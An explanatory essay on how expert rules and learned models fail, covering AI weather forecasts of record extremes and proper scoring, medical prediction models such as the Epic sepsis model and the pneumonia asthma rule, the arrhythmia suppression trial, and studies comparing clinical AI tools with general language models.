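A fairer method is to ask every model for probabilities and grade them with a proper score, one on which forecasters do best, on average, by stating the probability they believe. The Brier score, the squared penalty from the parole example, is proper. If the true chance of a record is 30%, a forecast of 30% gets the lowest average penalty.

| Stated chance of a record | Average penalty over all days | Penalty on record days only |
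|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| 60% | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0 |

When researchers score forecasts on all days, honest forecasts get the lowest penalty. If they score only the days when a record was broken, the best strategy is to forecast a record every day. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma.

Another proper score also measures how extreme the forecast was. Let F(z) be the forecast probability that the temperature is at most z, y the actual temperature and t the record. The penalty is

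∫ₜ^∞ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. This adds up the Brier penalty for every temperature above the record. With a record of 40 °C, a model that is certain of 39 °C has a penalty of 0 if the temperature is 38 °C and 3 if it is 43 °C. A model that gives 39 °C and 43 °C equal chances has a penalty of 0.75 either way.

Biegert, Allen and colleagues used this score in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (June 2026) to re-examine the four models Zhang and colleagues had compared. They converted each forecast into probabilities based on the outcomes of similar forecasts, so a forecast of 39.6 °C might become a 60% chance of a record. GraphCast then did better than HRES for every type of monthly record and every lead time they tested. Because they used the 2020 outcomes both to convert the forecasts and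 to score them, the result shows how much information the forecasts contained, not how well a forecaster could have done at the time.

Zhang then co-wrote an October study with some of these critics, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It tested forecasts for 2022 and included another learned model, Aurora. HRES generally did best when the researchers scored only the records that occurred, while Aurora generally did best on a score that penalised false alarms heavily. The reported miss and false-alarm rates imply the following figures for every 100 records that occurred.

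| Model | Heat records caught | False alarms for heat | Wind records caught | False alarms for wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53 | 99 | 38 | 62 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 30 | 9 | 19 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 18 | 4 | 14 |
| Aurora | 27 | 11 | 10 | 5 |

HRES catches 26 more heat records than Aurora and gives 88 more false alarms, or about 3.3 for each extra catch. A city choosing between these two forecasts as they stand should prefer HRES if missing a record is more than 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. It could also issue warnings when Aurora's forecast is slightly below the record, which would catch more records but cause more false alarms. The study found that the models contained roughly the same amount of information about records, though Pangu-Weather contained somewhat less.

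### Probabilistic models and the heat of 2022

Newer learned models produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts that shows the range of possible weather. ECMWF makes one by running its physics-based model 50 times from slightly different starting conditions. Wessel and colleagues compared the physics ensemble with two Google models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, on heat over land in 2022. They also tested the physics ensemble after statistically correcting it for its 2018 and 2019 forecast errors at each place. The ranges below cover forecasts half a day to five days ahead.

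| Ensemble | Records hotter than every member | Typical error of the ensemble average on records | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 39–45% | 2.8–4.1 °C | Baseline |
| Physics, corrected | 9–16% | 1.4–2.9 °C | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 1.4–2.9 °C | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 1.4–2.9 °C | 24% |

On 19 July 2022, the temperature in London was higher than any forecast in the physics ensembles from 36 and 12 hours earlier. The learned models, especially WeatherGen, had assigned substantial probability to temperatures close to the actual one.

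The statistical correction removed the physics ensemble's disadvantage in missed records and typical error. Much of the problem was therefore that its forecasts near the ground tended to be too cool and too narrowly spread, which simple statistics could fix. But the correction closed only a little over half the gap to WeatherNext 2 on the Brier score. The corrected ensemble also predicted too many records. They occurred only 72% as often as it forecast, compared with about 97% for WeatherNext 2.

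These results treated ECMWF's operational estimate of the weather as the truth, and the developers had fine-tuned both learned models on estimates of that kind. For 2022, that estimate contains 795,818 heat records and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 appear in both. When scored against ERA5, the learned models no longer had a consistent advantage. Measurements from 5,778 weather stations are a better check. Against those measurements, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% three days ahead and 19% three and a half days ahead. But about half of the station records were hotter than every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics ensemble.

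Wessel and colleagues defined records relative to the years 1979 to 2017, but WeatherNext 2's training data ran to 2021 and may have included similar heat in the same places. To address this, Van Velthoven and colleagues defined records relative to all years up to 2021. Measured against ERA5, four learned ensembles still scored 18% to 34% better than the physics ensemble on heat records two days ahead. When the researchers raised the threshold above the record by twice the usual year-to-year variation in monthly highs, the advantage grew to 55% to 62%.

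But only 28 cases were that extreme, and most of the improvement came from avoiding false alarms. In those 28 cases, WeatherNext 2 did 18% worse than the physics ensemble. Results for wind were mixed. A small version of GenCast, the model behind WeatherGen, scored 29% worse than the physics ensemble on wind records. When ECMWF's estimate was treated as the truth, three of the four learned models generally lost their advantage on heat that only just broke the record.

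### Published studies and hybrid models

A November 2026 review by Messori, Lau and colleagues, *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, covers 73 papers. It finds that learned models mostly do better on temperature extremes within the range of past data, and physics-based models do better on records. But the review excluded preprints, and only a handful of its papers deal explicitly with records. Almost all the evidence on records also concerns models that issue a single forecast, which are the only models the objection about averages applies to. For record heat, newer comparisons of probabilistic forecasts seem to be better evidence, and they favour learned models. The case for physics is stronger for record wind.

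The review also reports that hybrids produced some of the largest and most consistent gains. Most of them use a learned model to correct a physics-based forecast. One such correction reduced errors in wind gust forecasts during storms in the north-eastern United States by 47%. Other hybrids feed a learned model's large-scale forecast into a detailed physics-based model. When researchers did this with Pangu-Weather for the North China floods of July 2023, they could usefully forecast extreme rain 8.5 days ahead instead of three.

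Most of these studies compared the hybrid with the physics-based model alone, so they show the benefit of adding learning more clearly than the benefit of adding physics. In ECMWF's 2025 real-time competition for forecasts several weeks ahead, a system that corrected both physics-based and learned models outperformed six forecasting centres and AIFS, ECMWF's own learned model.

NeuralGCM gives more direct evidence about equations inside a model. Kochkov and colleagues trained it and GraphCast on data up to 2017 and tested them on the next five years. GraphCast's errors tended to grow as the test moved further from the training period, while NeuralGCM's showed no clear trend. *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (Chen, Leung and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of NeuralGCM with oceans up to 4 °C warmer, well outside its training data. Global temperature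 and rainfall responded much as they do in physics-based climate models, though the upper atmosphere did not. Nobody has observed such a world, so agreement with those models doesn't show that NeuralGCM is accurate.

Wessel and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between NeuralGCM and the physics ensemble in forecasting real record heat in the air above the surface. Fixed equations could plausibly help a learned model extrapolate, but these tests do not prove it.

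### Storms stronger than any in training

Learned models forecast a tropical cyclone's path better than its strength. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave better probabilities for a storm's position than the physics ensemble in about 90% of 41 storms from 2025. But it tended to underestimate the strongest winds, while the physics ensemble's average error in peak wind stayed below 10%. The learned models may have inherited this bias from their ERA5 training data, which makes cyclone winds too weak. Pangu-Weather forecast typhoon tracks from 2020 to 2024 better than physics-based models overall, but did poorly on rare sudden turns, according to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025).

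Removing the strongest storms from the training data is a cleaner test of extrapolation. Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues did this in 2025 with a learned model called FourCastNet. Messori and colleagues report that the retrained model was poor at forecasting Category 5 storms, the strongest class. Zhang and colleagues note that the model does much better when its training includes such storms.

Sun's team also studied the 2024 floods in Dubai, where rainfall was about twice the highest amount in the training data for that region. GraphCast and AIFS forecast it up to eight days ahead, which the researchers attribute to similar storms elsewhere in the training data. A local record is therefore not always new to a global model. For example, 40 °C was unprecedented in London but is ordinary in Seville, and a record temperature for January may be normal for March in the same place. Theory is likely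 to matter most for events unlike any in the training data from any region, and most of the records in these comparisons may not be such events.

### Physics behind the learned models

Most learned weather models still depend on physics-based systems. ECMWF produced ERA5 by combining past observations with an earlier version of its physics-based model, and learned models usually start each forecast from an estimate of current weather made in a similar way. Researchers have begun to build models that forecast directly from observations, but none of the models in these comparisons does. The success of these models shows that the last stage of a forecast can work without physical equations. A weather service that shut down its physics-based system would also lose its usual source of starting conditions.

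### Medicine and law have no such equations

The equations of motion are like an expert with a very small error in the break-even between assumptions and data. Scientists have tested them in many settings besides weather, so there is good reason to trust them beyond the historical record. The HEART score lacks this support, because no law of nature implies that its sum will work for patients unlike those its designers had seen. A hybrid like NeuralGCM could make sense for a few medical processes that are better understood, such as how the body clears certain drugs. Courts have no comparable knowledge for predicting whether a defendant will return.

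Even if learned models can match physics on record heat, they may still need expert knowledge in medicine. The weather models were trained on four decades of global data, and forecasts did not change the weather that followed. Hospital records are incomplete, and treatment changes the outcomes a model is meant to predict. Medical theory is weaker than physics, which is a reason to hold expert assumptions less firmly, but that does not supply the missing data.

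The testing methods carry over more easily. If a hospital judged models only on patients who turned out to have heart attacks, a model that predicted a heart attack for everyone would score well. The hospital should score predicted probabilities for all patients, including those who stayed well. Before replacing a model, it should check whether a simple correction for local patients removes most of the error. The Dubai forecasts also suggest that records from many hospitals could be useful, because a patient unlike anyone in one hospital's data may resemble several in another's.

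## How expert rules and learned patterns go wrong

Hospital records show what happened to patients after treatment, so a model trained on them can rate patients as low-risk when good care is the reason they survived. A well-known example comes from an American project in the mid-1990s that tested machine learning for predicting pneumonia patients' risk of death, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the project rejected its most accurate models.

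### Asthma in the pneumonia records

On one of the project's datasets, neural networks reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules. One rule was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that these patients died less often than others. If a doctor had used the rule to send them home, they would have lost the care that lowered their risk.

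Suppose that 20% of these patients would die at home, that intensive care cuts this to 8%, and that hospitals give it to all of them. A model trained on the records estimates the first of the risks below, but the doctor needs the second:

P(death | asthma, usual care) = 8%

P(death | asthma, sent home) = 20%

More records of the same kind would only make the 8% more precise. Testing the model on other patients from the same hospitals would not reveal the problem, because those patients received the same care. In his slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) notes that such a model is correct for an insurer forecasting deaths under usual care, but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment.

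The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to remove it but could not tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive intensive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The researchers therefore used logistic regression. That model had also learned that asthma was protective, but anyone could see the weight for asthma and change it.

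Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model, with a readable curve for each variable, to data from 14,199 of the project's patients, of whom 1,542 had died. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression, so making the model readable did not reduce accuracy here. The model again treated asthma as protective. In its curves, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, two suspicious patterns that the original project had missed.

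An expert can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting it implies that asthma makes no difference, which doctors think is false. Redrawing it requires an estimate from outside the data of how much asthma raises the risk, because the records contain few asthma patients who went without intensive care. Either change would probably lower the model's accuracy on the old records, so a hospital that chose models by that measure would prefer the dangerous, unedited version.

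Larger models are also harder to read. The same paper describes a second model, for hospital readmissions, with 3,956 variables. The researchers examined the six most important terms for each of three patients instead of trying to go through the whole model.

### The Epic sepsis model

Doctors' actions had the opposite effect on a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which sells medical record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updated it every 15 or 20 minutes.

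*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 (67%) of the sepsis cases. Only about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, and doctors had already given many of those with sepsis antibiotics in time. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, so it might have sped up treatment for about one in 38 flagged patients.

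Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction tool. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could score well by detecting orders from doctors who already suspected sepsis.

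*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this mattered in 77,582 stays at the same medical center by removing the later predictions in two steps. It treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that doctors suspected sepsis.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
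|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign that doctors suspected it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of all stays, so the alerts in the last row were about as good as picking patients at random. Some decline is unavoidable because earlier predictions are based on less data, but a fall to chance level suggests that most of the model's apparent predictive ability came from the doctors. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Epic replied that other organisations had published evidence of better patient outcomes with the same model in different workflows.

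The first version of Epic's sepsis model was a form of logistic regression, the kind of model that saved the pneumonia project. That did not help hospitals much, because the model was proprietary. Someone who could read its weights would have seen antibiotics among the inputs, but still would not have known how Epic had defined the onset of sepsis.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, uses a clinical definition of sepsis and can be trained on each hospital's own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four American health systems.

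| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC before the patient met the criteria | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis, when the model catches 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

When the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors suspected sepsis, version 2 still had an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90. The less readable model was therefore clearly better, probably because Epic had corrected the definition and the inputs. But the score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a threshold copied from elsewhere could be badly wrong. The study counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so it left out any cases they never treated. It also did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

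### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Expert reasoning can fail just as badly, and in the clearest example the harm was far more direct. Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the damaged muscle. Survivors with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, and extra beats can turn into a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, so doctors inferred that the drugs would prevent deaths. According to *Diagnostic and prognostic significance of premature ventricular complexes*, hospitals treated extra beats for two decades without trial evidence that this helped.

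The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial finally tested the inference in the late 1980s. Researchers first gave the drugs to 2,309 heart attack survivors. A drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them, and researchers randomly assigned only these patients to receive either that drug or a placebo. Because suppressing the extra beats was the accepted standard of success, treatment had already succeeded in every patient they compared.

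The *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months. Of 730 patients taking them, 56 died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). That is about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The researchers stopped this part of the trial early.

The original reasoning covered only one of the ways in which a drug can affect survival:

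total effect on deaths = effect through fewer extra beats + all other effects

Flecainide also slows electrical signals in the heart, which makes dangerous rhythms more likely where heart muscle is short of blood. Each step in the doctors' argument was plausible, but nobody had measured the drug's overall effect.

Doctors could hardly have discovered the mistake in ordinary practice. A doctor with 20 such patients would expect 1.5 deaths in ten months with the drugs and 0.6 without them. Because heart attack survivors sometimes die even without the drugs, one more death would not have looked like a side effect. Meanwhile, the doctor could see on every heart trace that the drugs were suppressing the extra beats.

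The experts had not all agreed, either. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) draws on a history by the philosopher Bennett Holman, in which the drug companies and the American regulator jointly organised a conference that accepted suppression of extra beats as sufficient evidence for approval. By Holman's account, the cardiologist who led the expert panel had industry support and prevented critical discussion. Even Bernard Lown, a prominent supporter of the theory about extra beats, had warned that only a minority of patients needed the drugs. A rule can therefore reflect the views of the people who ran a meeting, even if it looks like the consensus of the field.

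Guidelines later turned the trial's result into an overly broad rule. Tsiachris, Kotoulas and colleagues (2025), in *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, report that the guidelines extended the warning to related drugs and to other kinds of heart disease that the trial had not studied. In one study they cite, patients with stable coronary disease and no previous heart attack had a three-year death rate of 9.1% on flecainide and 19.3% on alternative drugs. Doctors probably gave flecainide to healthier patients, so this difference does not show that flecainide is safer. In another study, patients with obstructed arteries did worse on flecainide or a similar drug than on the alternatives. The evidence justifies new trials, but not dropping the warning.

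### Race in kidney equations and Watson for Oncology

Some expert rules begin as patterns in data. Laboratories estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. An equation that American hospitals widely used from 2009 multiplied its estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black. In the studies behind it, Black participants had better kidney function on average than others with the same creatinine level. The equation's designers chose to include race, and so applied this average difference to every Black patient.

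The factor could delay a transplant. In the United States, patients who are not yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a kidney once their estimated function falls to 20. A Black patient with an unadjusted result of 18 received an estimate of 20.9 and had to get sicker to qualify, as did any Black patient whose unadjusted result was between about 17.3 and 20.

In 2021, a task force of two American kidney societies recommended a new equation without race. The new equation also has errors, on average slightly underestimating kidney function for Black patients and slightly overestimating it for others. Although the old race factor could be removed by deleting one line of code, hospitals had to search years of records to repair its effects. In January 2023, the national transplant network began requiring them to find Black patients whom the factor had delayed and to backdate their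 waiting time. By spring 2024, more than 14,000 patients had been credited with an average of about two more years of waiting time.

IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system for recommending cancer treatments, drew on much narrower expertise. IBM developed it with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. A few of the hospital's specialists in each type of cancer supplied the preferred treatments, largely for invented patients. Internal IBM documents that became public in 2018 described unsafe and incorrect recommendations.

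Studies of Watson mostly measured how often it agreed with local doctors. The agreement rate shows only how similar two groups of doctors' preferences are, not which group is right when they differ. As with the heart drugs, evidence was missing on whether patients did better.

### Which errors inspection can find

People could read both the asthma rule and the rule to suppress extra heartbeats, but they spotted the error only in the first. Doctors rejected the asthma rule because it contradicted something they knew, while cardiologists found the heartbeat rule convincing because they already believed it. Inspecting a model reveals where it conflicts with expert opinion, so inspection works when that opinion is right. Finding errors in the opinion itself requires comparing outcomes.

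Researchers can also find errors in models that nobody can read. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a neural network that detected hip fractures in X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched patients on facts such as the scanner model and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, which is close to chance. The network had apparently been using signs of how the hospital handled each patient. To run this test, someone had to suspect that the scanner mattered.

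Expert rules and learned models also differ in whom their errors affect. A false expert rule usually affects everyone it covers in the same direction, as the race factor did. Errors in learned models are often concentrated in one group, such as patients with asthma, or vary between hospitals. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, which found that the first version of Epic's model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once.

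A uniform error does more harm in total but is easier to detect. The heart drug trial needed fewer than 1,500 patients because the drugs endangered a large share of those who took them. If a model is dangerous only for a group that makes up 2% of patients, a trial has to enrol 50 times as many people to include the same number of at-risk patients.

Both kinds of error are often simple to correct in principle but slow to correct in practice. Experts can delete a coefficient or reverse a recommendation, and developers can retrain a model. But according to Wong and colleagues, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first version of Epic's model as of August 2025, nearly three years after the second came out. Retraining can also bring an error back. If someone removes the asthma term and later refits the model to similar records, it will learn the same pattern again unless a constraint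 prevents it.

### How guidelines and models age

Even a correct rule can go out of date. Researchers checked 113 recommendations from four Spanish clinical guidelines against later studies. By their estimate, 8% were out of date after one year, 19% after three years and 22% after four. They counted a recommendation as out of date once a study appeared that could justify a change, which is a low bar. New evidence changed the direction of only one recommendation, and the reviewers often disagreed about which studies mattered.

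Newer figures come from COVID-19 guidelines, for which evidence accumulated unusually fast. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) followed 1,182 recommendations from NICE, which writes guidelines for the health service in England. Half were updated or withdrawn within 739 days. For drug recommendations, the median was 335 days.

A recommendation can last a long time without being sound. In the NICE study, recommendations based on expert consensus lasted a median of 739 days, compared with 321 for those based on quantitative studies. One likely reason is that few new studies tested the consensus advice, most of which was about how to organise services. The pattern was different in American heart guidelines, where researchers had run many trials. Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) compared the strongest recommendations in 11 guidelines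 with those in the next edition. About 80% were unchanged, and those based on several randomised trials were the least likely to be reversed, downgraded or dropped, according to a summary by 2 Minute Medicine.

Statistical models usually deteriorate more gradually, and the most common measure of their performance can fail to show the decline. EuroSCORE predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues report its performance on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011.

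| | Predicted deaths | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the period | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| End of the period | 7.6% | 2.8% |

The model overestimated risk by a factor of 1.4 at first and 2.7 at the end, as surgery improved and surgeons took on different patients. Its AUC showed no steady decline, because the model still gave higher-risk patients higher scores. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed this growing error. If a hospital had refused to operate above a fixed predicted risk, it would have turned away more and more suitable patients.

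A hospital's mix of patients can change suddenly. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that the new mix of patients may have made the model less accurate, though even accurate alerts can overwhelm a ward in a pandemic.

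A successful model can also distort the data later used to evaluate and retrain it. Van Calster and colleagues point out that if doctors treat the patients a model flags, some of the predicted events will not happen, and the model will seem to overestimate risk. If developers retrain it on those records, it could learn that the flagged patients are low-risk, which would repeat the asthma error. To avoid this, developers need to record what treatment each patient received and whether an alert prompted it.

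### Language models can inherit both kinds of error

A language model can learn old expert rules from medical texts and accidental patterns from descriptions of patients. In 2023, Stanford researchers asked four chatbots about medical beliefs involving race, and some answers still recommended using the race factor to estimate kidney function. Those chatbots are long out of date, but the cause of the error remains, because twelve years of papers and textbooks presented the factor as correct and stay in circulation after the guideline changes.

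Language models can also react to details with no medical meaning. MIT researchers reported in 2025 that adding typing errors or extra spaces to patients' messages made several models more likely to recommend self-care at home. Typing errors and extra spaces would not affect a fixed score because they are not among its inputs.

These errors are harder to correct than a wrong coefficient because a language model has no single weight for asthma or race. Developers can still test for them by changing only one fact in a record. If adding asthma to a pneumonia record makes a model more likely to recommend sending the patient home, they have found the error without examining the network's internals. They can also give the model the current guideline when it answers, though that helps only if the guideline is right.

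### What "validated" should mean

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is ever permanently validated, because patients, measurements and treatments differ between places and change over time. They still want more tests, and treat each one as evidence about a particular setting. Hospitals and companies, however, often call a rule or model "validated" after one successful test.

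A rule that binds a model should meet a higher standard than one that only advises it, because a model or a doctor can still reject bad advice. Before a hospital lets a rule override a model, it should know how the rule affects patient outcomes. Agreement with experts, a plausible mechanism or an improved test result is not enough, as Watson and the heart drugs showed.

The evidence should also come from patients like those the rule will cover, with the same measurements. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that testing a prediction model on new patients requires at least 100 to 200 people in the smaller of two groups, those who had the outcome and those who did not. In the four health systems that tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model, about 3.3% of encounters involved sepsis, so a hospital with that rate would need at least 3,000 encounters to include about 100 with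 sepsis. A small hospital may have to pool its records with those of similar hospitals.

A few limits cannot fully meet this standard. Nobody will run a trial of a tenfold overdose of morphine, but past accidents and knowledge of the drug are enough to justify a ban. This exception should cover only harms that are large, direct and well documented. The theory about extra heartbeats would not have qualified, because the benefit it predicted was several steps removed from anything doctors had observed.

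Each binding rule also needs a review date and someone with the authority to suspend it. A record for the troponin condition in the HEART Pathway, for example, could name the type of blood test, the patients and outcomes in the supporting study, and the date of the last local check. A change of test or a rise in missed heart attacks would trigger an early review. Without such a record, a hospital may keep enforcing a cutoff for a test it no longer uses.

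A rule is hardest to withdraw when following it prevents researchers from collecting the evidence needed to test it. After the heart drug trial, researchers excluded patients with many kinds of heart disease from flecainide studies, so there was little new evidence on whether the wider ban was justified. Tsiachris and colleagues describe a randomised trial, FLECA-ED, that is now comparing flecainide with another drug in patients who have coronary disease but no remaining shortage of blood to the heart. A hospital that binds a model to an uncertain rule should plan controlled exceptions like this trial from the start, with close monitoring and a condition for stopping early.

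## Are specialised medical systems safer than general models?

Hospitals that want a language model to follow current medical evidence can use one already adapted for doctors. OpenEvidence is free to American clinicians, while UpToDate Expert AI comes with a subscription to an established medical reference work. In June 2026, two studies compared such tools with general models and reached opposite conclusions.

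### What a clinical tool adds to a language model

OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI both have a language model at their core. Their makers keep the full designs secret, but tools of this kind typically work in four steps:

1. Software searches a library of medical sources for passages that bear on the doctor's question.
2. It adds the best matches to the model's prompt.
3. Standing instructions tell the model to answer from those passages, cite them and write for clinicians.
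4. The tool refuses questions that its makers consider unsuitable.

Engineers call this use of a library retrieval-augmented generation. Expert knowledge enters mainly through the choice of sources. OpenEvidence's *Announcements* lists agreements with the publishers of two leading journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*. *OpenEvidence at ISMPP Annual* (Nobes, Sanders and colleagues) adds the Cochrane reviews, which pool the results of clinical trials. The company has also begun to rate its sources using GRADE, a framework for judging the quality of medical evidence, according to *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI* (Pennic, 2026).

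A closed library strictly limits what a tool can cite, but it has less effect on what the tool writes, because the underlying model retains what it learned in pretraining. In *Reference Quality of OpenEvidence across Five Medical Specialties* (2026), Lotan, Omar and colleagues checked all 4,979 citations in OpenEvidence's answers to 150 prompts and confirmed none as invented. They did not check whether the cited papers supported the answers.

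Retrieval can also make an answer worse. Eric Oermann, a researcher at the hospital system NYU Langone, warns in Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026) that it can fetch the wrong references. Suppose a model is right in a share a₀ of cases without retrieval, a₁ with the right passages and a₂ with the wrong ones. If the search finds the right passages in a share r of cases, retrieval improves accuracy when

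r > (a₀ − a₂) / (a₁ − a₂)

If accuracy is 96% when the search succeeds (a₁) and 70% when it fails (a₂), retrieval helps a model that is right 80% of the time without it as long as the search succeeds in more than 38% of cases. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the search has to succeed in more than 77%. As general models improve, the search therefore has to become more reliable to be useful, unless the models also get better at ignoring irrelevant passages.

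Developers can also specialise a model by training it further on medical text. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that most medically trained models did no better than several general ones, though the medically trained MedGemma-27B often came second. The models differed in size and age, so the comparison does not show that medical training is useless.

### Two studies with opposite results

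The first study, *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026), came from Oermann's group. It used 500 questions from MedQA, written in the style of the American medical licensing exam, and 500 from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with marking criteria. It also used 100 questions that clinicians had put to NYU Langone's internal version of GPT. Twelve doctors marked the answers to these 100 questions for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. The doctors' marks below come from the study's peer review file, and the benchmark scores come from EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*.

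| System | MedQA | HealthBench | Clinicians' questions (mean mark, 1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Above 89.6% | 88.0% | 3.54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3% | 3.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Above 89.6% | 77.0% | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6% | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3% | 3.17 |

All 12 doctors ranked the general models above the clinical tools. Google's free search summaries scored 3.27, about the same as the tools.

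The second study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence during one week in June. It had 149 doctors from 36 states compare pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty and choose the better one on five criteria, again without knowing which system had written each answer. The table shows each system's margin, the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost.

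| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness | Source quality | Completeness | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 | +38.8 | +30.9 | +26.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 | −2.7 | +3.1 | +0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 | −14.1 | −3.8 | −8.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 | −22.1 | −30.2 | −18.0 |

The 25-point margin is the gap between how often doctors found OpenEvidence more accurate and how often they found the other model more accurate, so it does not mean that OpenEvidence was right 25% more often. Against GPT-5.5, for example, doctors found OpenEvidence more accurate in 45% of comparisons, GPT-5.5 more accurate in 15%, and the two about equal in the rest. Counting only answers that doctors called "much better" reduced OpenEvidence's overall accuracy margin to 9.6 points.

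The general models in both studies could search the web, so the studies compared a curated library with the open web. They provide little evidence about how a model would perform without retrieval.

### What could explain the reversal

Each study took its real questions from a platform on one side of the comparison, and doctors may use the two platforms for different purposes. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), Adam Rodman, a doctor who directs AI programmes at a Boston research centre, says he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a general model. However, the source of the questions cannot easily explain all of the difference between the studies' results, because Feng and colleagues also had doctors compare answers to 187 HealthBench questions. OpenEvidence led on accuracy there too, by 14 points, although it had done badly on HealthBench in the first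 study.

The two studies graded HealthBench differently. Vishwanath and colleagues had three of the general models they were testing mark each answer against fixed criteria. These judges could have favoured general models. But when Feng and colleagues asked three general models to compare the answers their doctors had seen, the models mostly agreed that OpenEvidence was best, even though GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. Judge bias therefore doesn't obviously explain the studies' different results, and the fixed criteria may have mattered more.

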